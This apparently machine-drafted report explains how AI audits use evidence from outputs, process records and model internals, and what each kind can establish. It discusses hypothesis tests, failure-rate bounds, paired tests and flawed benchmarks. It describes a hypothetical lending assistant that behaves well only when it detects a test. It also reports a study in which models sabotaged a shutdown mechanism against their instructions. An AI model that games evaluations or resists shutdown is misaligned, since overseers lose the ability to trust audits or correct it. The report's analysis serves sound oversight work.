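# Auditing AI systems by output, process and structure: what each kind of evidence can establish about behaviour

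## Outputs, process and structure, and the claims an audit makes

An audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of it against stated claims or criteria. The claims may be the developer's own, such as a promise that a model refuses to write malware. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or a set of ethical principles. Companies audit their own products or hire outside firms to do so. Regulators, journalists and university researchers also audit systems they had no part in building, sometimes without the developer's help.

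AI auditing borrows from financial auditing and social science. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern auditing from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. Social scientists also use the word "audit" for a kind of field experiment. In one that Mökander describes, two economists answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under black-sounding ones. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. The economists found this without access to the recruiters' deliberations, and many audits of algorithms use the same design.

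Writers disagree about whether an audit has to be independent. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, include independence in the definition. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count a company's internal auditors, firms it hires and third parties it does not hire as auditors. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's examination of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance". Here, "audit" covers the examination whoever carries it out, because independence matters much more to whether an auditor should be believed than to what honestly collected evidence can establish.

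### Three places to look for evidence

An auditor can examine what a system produced (output), how it produced it (process), or what stays the same in the system from one interaction to the next (structure). Computer scientists, auditors and cognitive scientists all draw similar distinctions, under various names and for various purposes. This report orders them as output, process and structure.

*Output* is what the system finally delivers in an interaction: an answer, a decision, a file or an action. If someone asks a chat assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together, the output is the reply. An agent is a language model that can use software tools over several steps, and its output often includes a change in the world. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives engineers the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its work with the message "Your flight has been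 booked". An auditor can check whether the booking exists in the airline's database. The message and the reservation are both outputs, but the reservation is more important.

*Process* is the series of steps that led to one output. Auditors learn about it from tool calls, logs, intermediate results and the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its answer (often called the chain of thought). For the question about medicines, the process might be a paragraph of reasoning and a web search. For the flight, it is every fare the agent looked up and every payment it attempted. If the agent books the right flight after first trying another customer's stored card, the output is good but the process is bad, and the reservation in the database looks the same as if the agent had never tried that card. A reasoning trace needs more careful interpretation than a payment log because the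 model writes it. Its "faithfulness" is the degree to which it reports the factors that determined the answer.

*Structure* is whatever persists across interactions, including the model's weights and internal representations, its stable tendencies of behaviour, and the fixed parts of the deployed system. A chat assistant may have a stable tendency to agree with whatever the user already believes about the medicines, and its operator may have added a permanent instruction to recommend a pharmacist. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on the fixed parts around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the task's state and runs the loop. A line in the flight agent's harness that blocks payments above a set sum is part of the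 structure, but examining the model would not reveal it.

These categories can overlap. Some harnesses let an agent keep a file of notes between sessions. Writing a note is a step in one session's process, but in later sessions the note is part of the structure that shapes what the agent does. An auditor who examines the model and the harness but not the notes may miss the part that changed.

### Weights, activations and access

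A language model is a very long calculation. Its *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every user until someone trains the model further. Its *activations* are the numbers the calculation produces on the way from a particular input to an output. Auditors usually study activations to learn how the model represents things. If the same pattern of activations stands for "this applicant has missed payments" in every application, that correspondence is a lasting feature of the model. Evidence about it is therefore evidence about structure rather than process, even though the model computes its activations afresh for each input.

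How much of this an auditor sees depends on permission. *Black-box access* is permission only to send inputs and see outputs. Cen and Alur compare it to the access an ordinary user of ChatGPT or Google Search has. *White-box access* is permission to inspect and alter the weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes under this the use of gradients (measures of how the result would shift if each number were changed slightly) and fine-tuning (further training on chosen material). There are many levels between the two, such as permission to see the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word. One level, close to white-box access, lets auditors run any procedure on the model as long as they cannot copy its weights.

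According to Casper and colleagues, test sets and hand-written attacks require only query access to the model. Gradient-based attacks, the study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning require white-box access, or a form of it that doesn't allow copying the model. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

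Black-box, intermediate and white-box access correspond only loosely to evidence about outputs, process and structure. An auditor can read reasoning traces and tool logs without access to the weights, but a strict black box hides these records, and the provider decides whether to show them. An auditor can also infer structure from outside. Mökander quotes one definition in which the whole purpose of an algorithm audit is to query the system repeatedly and infer its hidden workings from the answers. The résumé experiment worked this way.

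Auditors have trouble inferring the cause of an output from outside the system when several components contribute to it. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let auditors study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. Suppose a chat assistant declines every request for malware. The model may have learned to decline, or it may comply and have its reply blocked by a filter. Both cases produce the same outputs, but they would differ if the operator sold a version without the filter.

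### Audits of management

A reader who goes from here to the literature on AI governance will meet "process-oriented" audits, and the phrase means something else there. Mökander contrasts technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties and capabilities of AI systems, with process-oriented audits, which examine the developer's governance structures and quality management. An auditor of the latter kind asks how the company trains its staff, assembles its data, tests for limitations before release and monitors the system afterwards. "Process" in that usage belongs to an organisation and runs for years. In the sense defined above it belongs to one answer, and may last four seconds. ("Structure" has a similar problem, since "governance structures" are committees and reporting lines.)

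Either of the two can exist without the other. A bank may have impeccable procedures for approving its software and still be unable to say how the software reached its decision on a given loan, while a hobbyist with no procedures may keep a perfect log of every step an agent took. Mökander thinks that good auditing should combine technical testing with the examination of management. The present division is compatible with that view but covers only the technical half.

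An older division, which Mökander also reports, comes closer. It separates functionality audits, which examine the rationale behind decisions, from code audits, which review the source code, and impact audits, which study the effects of a system's outputs. Code audits fit neural networks poorly because a language model's source code sets out the form of the calculation, while nearly everything of interest is in the weights.

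### Four claims

The kind of claim an audit makes is distinct from the kind of evidence it uses. Audit reports tend to conflate four claims that need separate support.

A claim of *occurrence* states that something happened, such as that the agent deleted a customer's file on 3 March. One trustworthy record is enough to establish it. Such a claim can disprove an assurance that the system never deletes customers' files, but it doesn't show how often the system does so.

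A claim of *frequency* states how often something happens under stated conditions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as "in setting S, according to evaluator E, behaviour B occurs at rate p". People often forget to specify the evaluator. In one experiment, they rescored the same model answers using different automated judges and different cut-offs for what counted as misaligned, and the reported rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A percentage therefore means little unless the scorer is also reported, and any finite number of trials leaves sampling error as well.

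A claim of *cause* states why the behaviour occurred. Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which one group of researchers reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. The report encouraged the interpretation that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Other researchers then traced much of the behaviour to ambiguity in the instructions and to the incentive to finish the task. The sabotage had still occurred, but the new explanation changed the remedy, since an ambiguous instruction can be fixed by rewriting it. To support a claim of cause, an investigator normally has to change the supposed cause, hold other things steady and see whether the behaviour changes too.

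The remaining claim is about what the system would do in *untried conditions*, meaning circumstances that no one has yet put to it. Philosophers call the underlying property a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, even if those conditions have never occurred. A glass on a shelf, for example, is fragile even if nothing has ever struck it. Cen and Alur include claims of this sort under "prospective" audits, which may assess how a system would behave in, say, an extreme scenario. They count it as an advantage of black-box access that auditors can test a system on hypothetical cases before release. Once an auditor has tested a case, however, it is no longer untried, and the result is another observation. Most readers of an audit care about the claim regarding the cases that remain untested. Casper and colleagues stress that these are always the vast majority,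 because a language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could test.

To draw conclusions about untried cases, an auditor must either assume that they resemble the tried ones in every way that matters, or know what causes the system's behaviour and therefore which differences matter. This is why disputes over cause take up so much of the auditing literature. Even a regulator who has little interest in how a lending system works internally wants to know how it will treat next year's applicants.

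Auditors don't have to establish the four claims in a fixed order. An engineer may know exactly why an agent crashed once without knowing how often it will crash, and a tester may have an excellent estimate of a failure rate but be unable to explain any of the failures.

### Two published schemes of evidence

Two works from 2026 each sort evidence about AI behaviour into three levels. The schemes differ in what they sort, although they look similar at first.

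Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence in research that ascribes human-like failings, such as deception or scheming, to language models. Behavioural evidence shows that the model does a certain thing in a certain setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a further effect that matters for safety, such as misleading people across different users and wordings. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and it requires both intervention and tests of rival explanations. They insist that these are levels of what a result allows someone to claim, and that a study may reach the causal level on a narrow point without having shown a downstream harm. In their view, behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or disclosure, functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting deployment, and causal-mechanistic evidence suits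 safety arguments that must hold when conditions change.

The scheme of van Duijn and colleagues, from a textbook chapter on whether language models can be said to think, sorts evidence by where it is gathered. They illustrate it with a test from child psychology. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and while he is out someone moves it to the green one. The model has to say where Maxi will look. At the behavioural level, the researcher scores the answer. A model that answers "blue" may be keeping track of Maxi's belief, or it may have met the puzzle in its training data. At the representational level, the researcher trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the activations, to check whether the model encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is separately from where it actually is. At the mechanistic level, the researcher changes the model's internals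 and observes the effect. If shifting the encoded belief from blue to green changes the answer to "green", the representation probably played a part in the answer. *Ablation*, removing or disabling an internal component to see whether behaviour changes, also belongs at this level.

| Scheme | Level | Where the evidence lies | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Behavioural | Outputs | Occurrence, frequency |
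| Gupta and colleagues | Functional | Effects outside the system | Frequency of a consequence |
| Gupta and colleagues | Causal-mechanistic | Wherever the intervention falls: prompt, training, harness or internals | Cause, and some untried conditions |
| van Duijn and colleagues | Behavioural | Outputs | Occurrence, frequency; cause only indirectly |
| van Duijn and colleagues | Representational | Structure | That the model encodes certain information |
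| van Duijn and colleagues | Mechanistic | Structure | Cause |

Both behavioural levels match examining outputs well enough. The representational and mechanistic levels both fall under structure, but separating them is useful because a model may encode a fact that it never uses. The functional level has no counterpart among output, process and structure because it concerns what happens to people after the system produces its output. It is closest to the impact audits of the older division.

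The word "mechanistic" in the table is slightly misleading. Van Duijn and colleagues take it to imply access to the weights, which is one reason they give for why such evidence is scarce. They found almost none for agents studied in interaction. Gupta and colleagues allow the cause to be a prompt or a training signal as well as an internal component. An auditor with only black-box access can vary a prompt, and so can sometimes support a causal claim without examining the model's internals.

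Neither scheme gives process a level of its own. A reasoning trace is text that the model produces, which would make it behaviour, but people read it for an account of the mechanism. The textbook's summary of the evidence on self-knowledge, for example, puts tests of whether traces are faithful in the mechanistic column. There is a fair case for treating process separately, if only because a log of tool calls records steps that took place, which neither a final answer nor a set of weights does.

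### Three lending assistants

In a hypothetical example, a bank is considering three AI assistants that approve or decline loans. It tests each on the same 3,000 applications, and all three make the same decision on every application.

Assistant A decides loan applications by repayment history, and assistant B decides them by postcode. In the test set, every applicant with a good history lives in a postcode that B favours and every applicant with a bad history lives elsewhere, so A and B make the same decisions. Assistant C acts like A when an application resembles a test and like B otherwise.

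Claims of occurrence and frequency are the same for all three systems. For example, each approved application number 1,207, and each agreed with the bank's repayment criterion 3,000 times out of 3,000. Claims about cause and about untried conditions differ. The difference in untried conditions affects applicants in ordinary use, where A approves someone with a spotless record and the wrong postcode, but B and C refuse them.

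What do the 3,000 decisions contribute towards telling the assistants apart? A simple rule answers this. A finding favours one hypothesis over another only by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give it. If E is the finding and H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses, the ratio is

P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂),

where P(E | H₁) is the probability of finding E if H₁ is true. Someone who began with odds between the hypotheses multiplies those odds by the ratio to get the new ones. When the ratio is 1, the odds stay where they were.

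If each assistant follows its rule without fail, "the system is A", "the system is B" and "the system is C" all give the observed decisions a probability of 1, so the ratio between any two of these probabilities is 1. More applications of the same kind, however many, would leave the ratio at 1, because the three hypotheses predict the same decisions for all of them. The test can still rule out other hypotheses. An assistant that approved loans by tossing a fair coin would match these decisions with a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁰³, so the bank can dismiss that hypothesis.

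Suppose the auditor now adds an application from someone with a good history and a disfavoured postcode, and that each assistant follows its own rule 99 times in 100. The probability of approval is then 0.99 if the system is A and 0.01 if it is B, a ratio of 99 in favour of A. An auditor who started at odds of 4 to 1 for B should, after seeing an approval, hold odds of about 25 to 1 for A. This single case helps distinguish A from B, which the other 3,000 could not do. The ratio between A and C is still 1 if the new application looks like a test, because C then behaves as A does.

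The same arithmetic applies to evidence about process and structure, which helps distinguish A from B only if one is more likely than the other to produce it. A reasoning trace that cites repayment history favours A only to the extent that B would be less likely to write one. A probe that finds the postcode in the activations favours B only to the extent that A's activations would be less likely to contain it, and A may well encode the postcode because it is on the form, without ever using it.

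Some auditors will prefer to put this in terms of statistical tests. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a test of a starting presumption, for example that a system complies with the law. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn the presumption, and the auditor sets in advance how often the test may raise a false alarm. Statisticians disagree about whether the probability ratio captures everything that data can show, and those who rely on such tests generally think it doesn't. The disagreement doesn't matter in the bank's case, because if B and A give every possible result of a test the same probability, the test will correctly flag B exactly as often as it wrongly flags A.

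The rule compares only the hypotheses someone has thought to list. A bank that had listed only A and B would have run the extra application, seen the approval, and bought C.

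## The case for judging a system by its outputs

The bank's 3,000 test decisions did not distinguish its three lending assistants. Many auditors would still begin with those decisions, because a system's outputs are what affect people. An applicant who is wrongly refused has lost the loan whatever went on inside the system. Bad medical advice harms the patient who follows it, however sensible the reasoning behind it. Some laws also focus on outputs. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of the software that employers use to screen candidates. The audit concerns disparate impact, meaning how far the results differ between groups. Cen and Alur doubt that such an audit needs anything beyond black-box access, provided the auditor knows what population of candidates the software will be used on.

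Outputs can also expose a problem that the system's owner does not want to discuss. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines owned and that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and the airline's staff learned to choose sorting rules that put American's flights there. Agents and rival airlines noticed from the screen alone that the top result was often an American flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and the airline's president told Congress that American had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the regulator ordered reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria.

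### From housing audits to online platforms

Most audits of this kind are based on the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Some audit studies send actors to apply for a job or a mortgage in person. Others send written applications, like the fictitious résumés described earlier. Written applications give cleaner evidence because two actors always differ in more than their race. Researchers keep the designs simple, often using a coin toss and a comparison of percentages, because the results may be used in court.

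Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing search engines and other online platforms by their outputs. They thought asking for the source code instead was unlikely to help much, because a discriminatory algorithm won't contain a line telling it to discriminate by race, and its behaviour may depend on the data it processes. Reddit had published part of the code that ranks its posts, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that code did. Some of them turned to an output audit, feeding the code data and watching the results.

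Outsiders can run such tests without the developer's cooperation, which is a large part of their appeal. Sandvig and colleagues warned in 2014, however, that automated queries and false user accounts could breach a platform's terms of service and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They preferred to recruit real people, paid or volunteer, to use the platform and report what they saw.

Cen and Alur also argue that an auditor who sees only the training data, the training procedure or the architecture without its weights can't establish what the bank's assistant will do with an application, because models that share any one of these can behave quite differently. A decision from the assistant, by contrast, is evidence about that particular model. They therefore treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, though they don't think it always suffices.

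The method also works across different systems. The bank can run its 3,000 applications through A, B, C and whatever replaces them in two years, even if the replacement works on entirely different principles, because its auditors don't need to understand how any of them works. Cen and Alur overstate the case when they say that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, whereas human recruiters can behave better when they know an auditor is watching. Assistant C would also behave better when it detected an audit.

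### The audit as a hypothesis test

An auditor with a stack of outputs needs a rule for turning them into a verdict, and Cen and Alur's test of a starting presumption supplies one. The auditor writes the requirement as a quantity g(f) that must be zero or less if the system f complies. If the bank allows an error rate of at most 1%, g(f) is the error rate minus 0.01. There are then two hypotheses:

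H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 (the system complies)

H₁: g(f) > 0 (the system does not comply)

The starting presumption, that the system is compliant, is called the null hypothesis (H₀). The auditor chooses the inputs, collects the outputs and applies a decision rule fixed in advance. The rule can flag a compliant system (a false positive) or pass a non-compliant one (a false negative). One common approach is to cap the false-positive rate, often at 5%, and then look for the rule that catches the most non-compliant systems.

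Suppose the bank tests an assistant on 500 randomly chosen applications for which it knows the right decision. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 1% makes ten or more errors about 3% of the time, and nine or more about 7% of the time. To stay under the 5% cap, the auditor flags any assistant that makes ten or more. This rule catches an assistant with a 3% error rate 93% of the time, but one with a 2% error rate, twice what the bank allows, only 54% of the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an assistant meets the bank's limit.

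The auditor can also reverse the presumption, so that the system counts as non-compliant until the evidence shows otherwise. The 5% cap then applies to the chance of wrongly clearing a non-compliant system, and the assistant passes only if it makes at most one error on the same 500 applications. An assistant that makes five errors would therefore fail, although it would pass under the original presumption on the same evidence.

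Cen and Alur think lawmakers have been careless about this choice. The rules for Local Law 144 require enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify the null hypothesis. If the null is compliance, the burden of proof falls on the auditor, and an employer does best to release as little data as the rules permit, whereas a null of non-compliance gives the employer a reason to release more. A test also can't confirm its null hypothesis, only reject it, so if the null is compliance and the software really is fair, no amount of data will produce the significant result that the rules require.

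### No failures in 3,000 trials

Developers often report that a system produced no harmful outputs in testing. How much that establishes depends on the number of trials, and the calculation is short. Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor rules out every value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

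(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to work by the statisticians Clopper and Pearson in 1934. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n shortcut to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

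For the bank's 3,000 decisions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A million decisions drawn from the same distribution could therefore include up to about 1,000 failures, though the data are also consistent with none. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when failures are rare, an auditor needs a very large sample to get a lower bound above zero.

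The 95% describes the method. An auditor who uses it on many systems will set the bound too low for at most about one in twenty of them. That doesn't mean this assistant has a 95% chance of failing less than 0.1% of the time, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful replies. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security vendor. AdvBench, a widely cited set of such tests, has 520 prompts, and a run with no harmful replies gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. A model that replies harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would still have such a run 59% of the time. Getting that figure below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 300,000 if the harm rate is one in 100,000.

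A clean result is good evidence about common harms but nearly useless for rare ones, so Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. A model with a 0.5% harm rate is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a harmful output as a model with a 1% rate. When the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the model with the lower rate is only 1.3 times as likely to do so.

Real tests rarely satisfy the assumption of independence. Prompts are often variations on a template, and a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. If each template yields ten prompts and the correlation between results from the same template is 0.1, Kaur's rough correction divides the sample size by 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Auditors must also decide what counts as a trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts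 led to a response worse than a standard refusal, but the model had answered each prompt five times. As Kaur points out, readers can't calculate the rate per response from those figures, which matters because users receive individual responses.

The formula also assumes that the tester chose n beforehand. Many developers watch the results arrive and stop when they look good enough, which voids the guarantee. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks the results and whenever they stop. The bound is on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. This probability matters because a team that has watched an agent delete a database can guard against that, but may still be exposed to failures it hasn't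 thought of. Naturalists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they meet will belong to a new species. On recorded sessions of coding agents, the new bound was tighter than the simpler ones that Li and colleagues compared it with.

Any such bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, unless the auditor knows how the two populations differ and corrects for it. Kaur puts the point bluntly: without an assumption linking the test to deployment, a clean run places no upper limit at all on the rate of harm in deployment. On the bank's test B earned the same 0.1% bound as A, and B will go on to refuse nearly every good applicant from the wrong postcode. (How well tests predict ordinary use is partly an empirical matter, and a disputed one.)

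A few well-chosen trials can provide more evidence than many ordinary ones. Kaur imagines an expert attack that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails against the model under test, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If dangerous models mishandled 0.1% of the prompts on a fixed list and acceptable models 0.05%, a model would have to handle about 4,400 prompts without an error to raise the odds as much. These figures are hypothetical. To obtain real ones, an auditor would have to try the attack on a reference model known to be dangerous, which Kaur says laboratories seldom report doing.

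### Changing one feature at a time

The bank's most useful test is a pair of applications that are identical except for the postcode. If the assistant approves one and refuses the other, that suggests the postcode mattered, because nothing else in the applications differed. But a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should submit each version many times and compare the approval rates.

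Earlier, a single application from a good payer in a disfavoured postcode was enough to separate A from B, but only because the bank knew both rules. If an unfamiliar assistant had refused that applicant, the reason might have been income, age or something nobody had listed. In a pair of applications, income and age are the same on both forms, so they can't explain a difference in the decisions. The researchers who sent out résumés made them comparable on average by assigning the names at random. An auditor of software can do better, because the same assistant can judge each version in a separate session without having seen the other. Auditors who only collect what ordinary users see have no such control. Sandvig and colleagues observe that if poorer users get worse search results, the cause could be any of several things.

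A passes the paired test, which changes only the postcode, and B fails it. C also passes if it classifies the applications as a test, in which case the result doesn't distinguish it from A. If the new postcode doesn't match the street address, the mismatch may help C detect the test.

A difference within a pair shows that the feature affects the output, but not how. B might apply a rule about postcodes, or it might use them to guess the value of an applicant's house. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the postcode might matter only for applicants with middling incomes, or the assistant might infer the neighbourhood from the street name, which the auditor did not change.

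The bank knew which feature to vary, but an auditor working with a long prompt may not. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a way to test every part of the prompt. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The method replaces one token with a near neighbour, such as a word of similar meaning, and collects many answers to both the original prompt and the altered one. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor can then check whether answers to the two prompts differ from each other more than answers to the same prompt do. Repeating this for each token produces a map of the prompt, with each token shaded according to its influence on the answers.

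In one example from Rauba and colleagues, a model's legal advice changed with the name of the person concerned, which should have been irrelevant. In another, about treatment for a patient, none of the five most influential words had a statistically significant effect. They also ranked the words of the medical prompt by influence for seven models, all of them old by now, and the rankings had little in common. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An auditor would be unwise to reuse one model's ranking for its successor.

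Auditors have no known correct answers to check these maps against, and the maps depend on which substitute word the method picks and how it measures similarity. If an auditor tests 200 tokens at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will appear to matter even if none does. Cen and Alur warn of the same problem when auditors test one system against many criteria. The maps are probably most useful for suggesting which features deserve a paired test.

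### A verdict is only as good as its criterion

So far the bank has known which decisions were correct. Auditors often rely on a marking scheme that somebody else wrote, and the scheme may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard measure of coding ability, is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, writes a fix, and gets credit only if the fix passes every hidden test. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having experts remove faulty problems from a larger collection.

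OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company rechecked the benchmark by having at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix could do without. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single fault, while its tests cover three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

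The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that OpenAI chose because o3, a strong model, kept failing them. Tests that reject good work are most likely to turn up among such problems. The figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, even if all the others are sound. The selection also largely excluded tests that accept a bad fix, since those would mostly be among the problems that o3 appeared to solve.

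Engineers found the flaws by reading the problems. Running the models more often would not have revealed them and would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The bank could make the same mistake. If its "correct" decisions come from loan officers who favoured certain postcodes, B will get full marks for copying those decisions.

### Which claims outputs support alone

With a sound criterion, outputs alone can establish that something occurred and provide an estimate of how often it occurs under test conditions. A random sample also supports claims about untested cases, provided that they come from the same distribution and the system treats them as it treated the test cases. The outputs can't show that the system treats both the same way, and C treats them differently.

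Paired tests support a causal claim when the cause is in the input. They don't reveal the system's internal rule. Cen and Alur also concede that black-box audits reveal nothing about the developer's intentions and don't necessarily show how to fix a fault. Causes in a model's training are also hard to find this way. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench problems its reviewers thought almost impossible. One solution needed a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description didn't explicitly require. The model's fix passed, and from the result alone it would have looked like skill or a lucky guess. But in its reasoning trace, the model recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

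## The case for examining how an output was produced

GPT-5.2's fix with the edit_only parameter could have come from skill, memory or luck, and each implies a different chance of success on the next problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has an 80% chance of fixing a fault in a company's private software if it can work out such a parameter from the code, 20% if it relies on remembering public code, and 5% if it guesses. An auditor who sees only the passing fix, and thinks the three explanations equally likely, should expect success 35% of the time. If a record of how the model produced the fix identifies the right explanation, that forecast changes to 80%, 20% or 5%. The forecast will shift in this way whenever skill, memory and luck can all produce the same output.

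Some requirements also apply to the process. A flight-booking agent that tries to pay with another customer's stored card violates such a requirement, even if it then books the right flight.

### Block's machine

Ned Block makes the best-known philosophical argument that process matters in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. On his view, two systems could respond identically in every situation, actual or possible, even though only one of them is intelligent.

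Block's target is the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge types messages to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges may be gullible or prejudiced against machines, he first revises the test so that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After each further remark, it does the same with the strings that begin with the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up.

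Block imagines a machine that would reply sensibly to anything, but a programmer thought of every reply in advance. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

One objection to Block is that he has given the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the case of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops treating his games as evidence of his intelligence, so the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances. Block also doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently, and he rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up stored conversations. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that a machine that looks up stored conversations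 lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

Block's machine is of limited use as an example for auditors. By construction it does as well in untested conversations as in tested ones, so someone who only wants to predict its replies can ignore how it produces them. Jones's case is closer to the auditor's problem because his method stops working when he faces only one opponent, and the record of his moves in either game doesn't show this.

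Nobody could build a machine that holds a conversation purely by looking up stored replies. Someone who types 2,400 words in an hour from a vocabulary of 20,000 has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings to choose from. Most are gibberish, but there are still more sensible ones than any machine could store. When a real model copes with a long and unfamiliar conversation, its outputs alone are therefore enough to rule out pure lookup. But the answers to a public test of 500 problems take up very little space, so a model could realistically pass one by lookup.

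### A standard for process

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, go further than Block. They argue that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished proof or painting is only a trace of that activity. They call two systems "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same outputs, and "strongly equivalent" to the extent that their processes share seven features, which include revising after failure, tolerating uncertainty and deciding which problems are worth solving. A brain and a computer can share these features without running the same algorithm. Richardson and colleagues propose "process audits" that would give people and machines the same tasks and rate them on all seven features.

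Richardson and colleagues' best illustration is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still matches people's choices when researchers remove the task's instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use what the instructions mean. Richardson and colleagues therefore count it as at most weakly equivalent to human cognition.

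Centaur's case is relevant even to a bank that reasonably wants correct decisions and doesn't care whether its assistant is intelligent, because a model that ignores its instructions will go wrong when the instructions change. The researchers found this problem by changing the input and looking at the output, as in the paired tests described earlier, and didn't need any record of Centaur's process.

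### What each record contains

An auditor who does have records of the process will usually find several kinds, and they are not equally direct.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The commands an agent issued and the results it got back | Why it issued them |
| File changes | How a file differed before and after a step | Which program made the change, if several could have |
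| Messages between agents | What one agent sent to another | Whether the message was true, and whether anyone acted on it |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote before its answer | Whether that text reflects what determined the answer |

If a lending assistant's reasoning trace includes "I have checked the repayment record" but its tool-call log shows no such check, the auditor should trust the log. Richardson and colleagues call reasoning traces at best a partial and unreliable record of what produced an output. Experiments are needed to measure how unreliable they are.

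Logs are much weaker evidence of purpose. In a later essay, Block points out that the same movements could be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause. Likewise, an agent that opens a test file may be looking for the fault it has to fix or for the expected answer. The log entry is the same either way, so to tell which it was, an auditor has to look at what the agent wrote beforehand and what it did next.

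### One model, three time horizons

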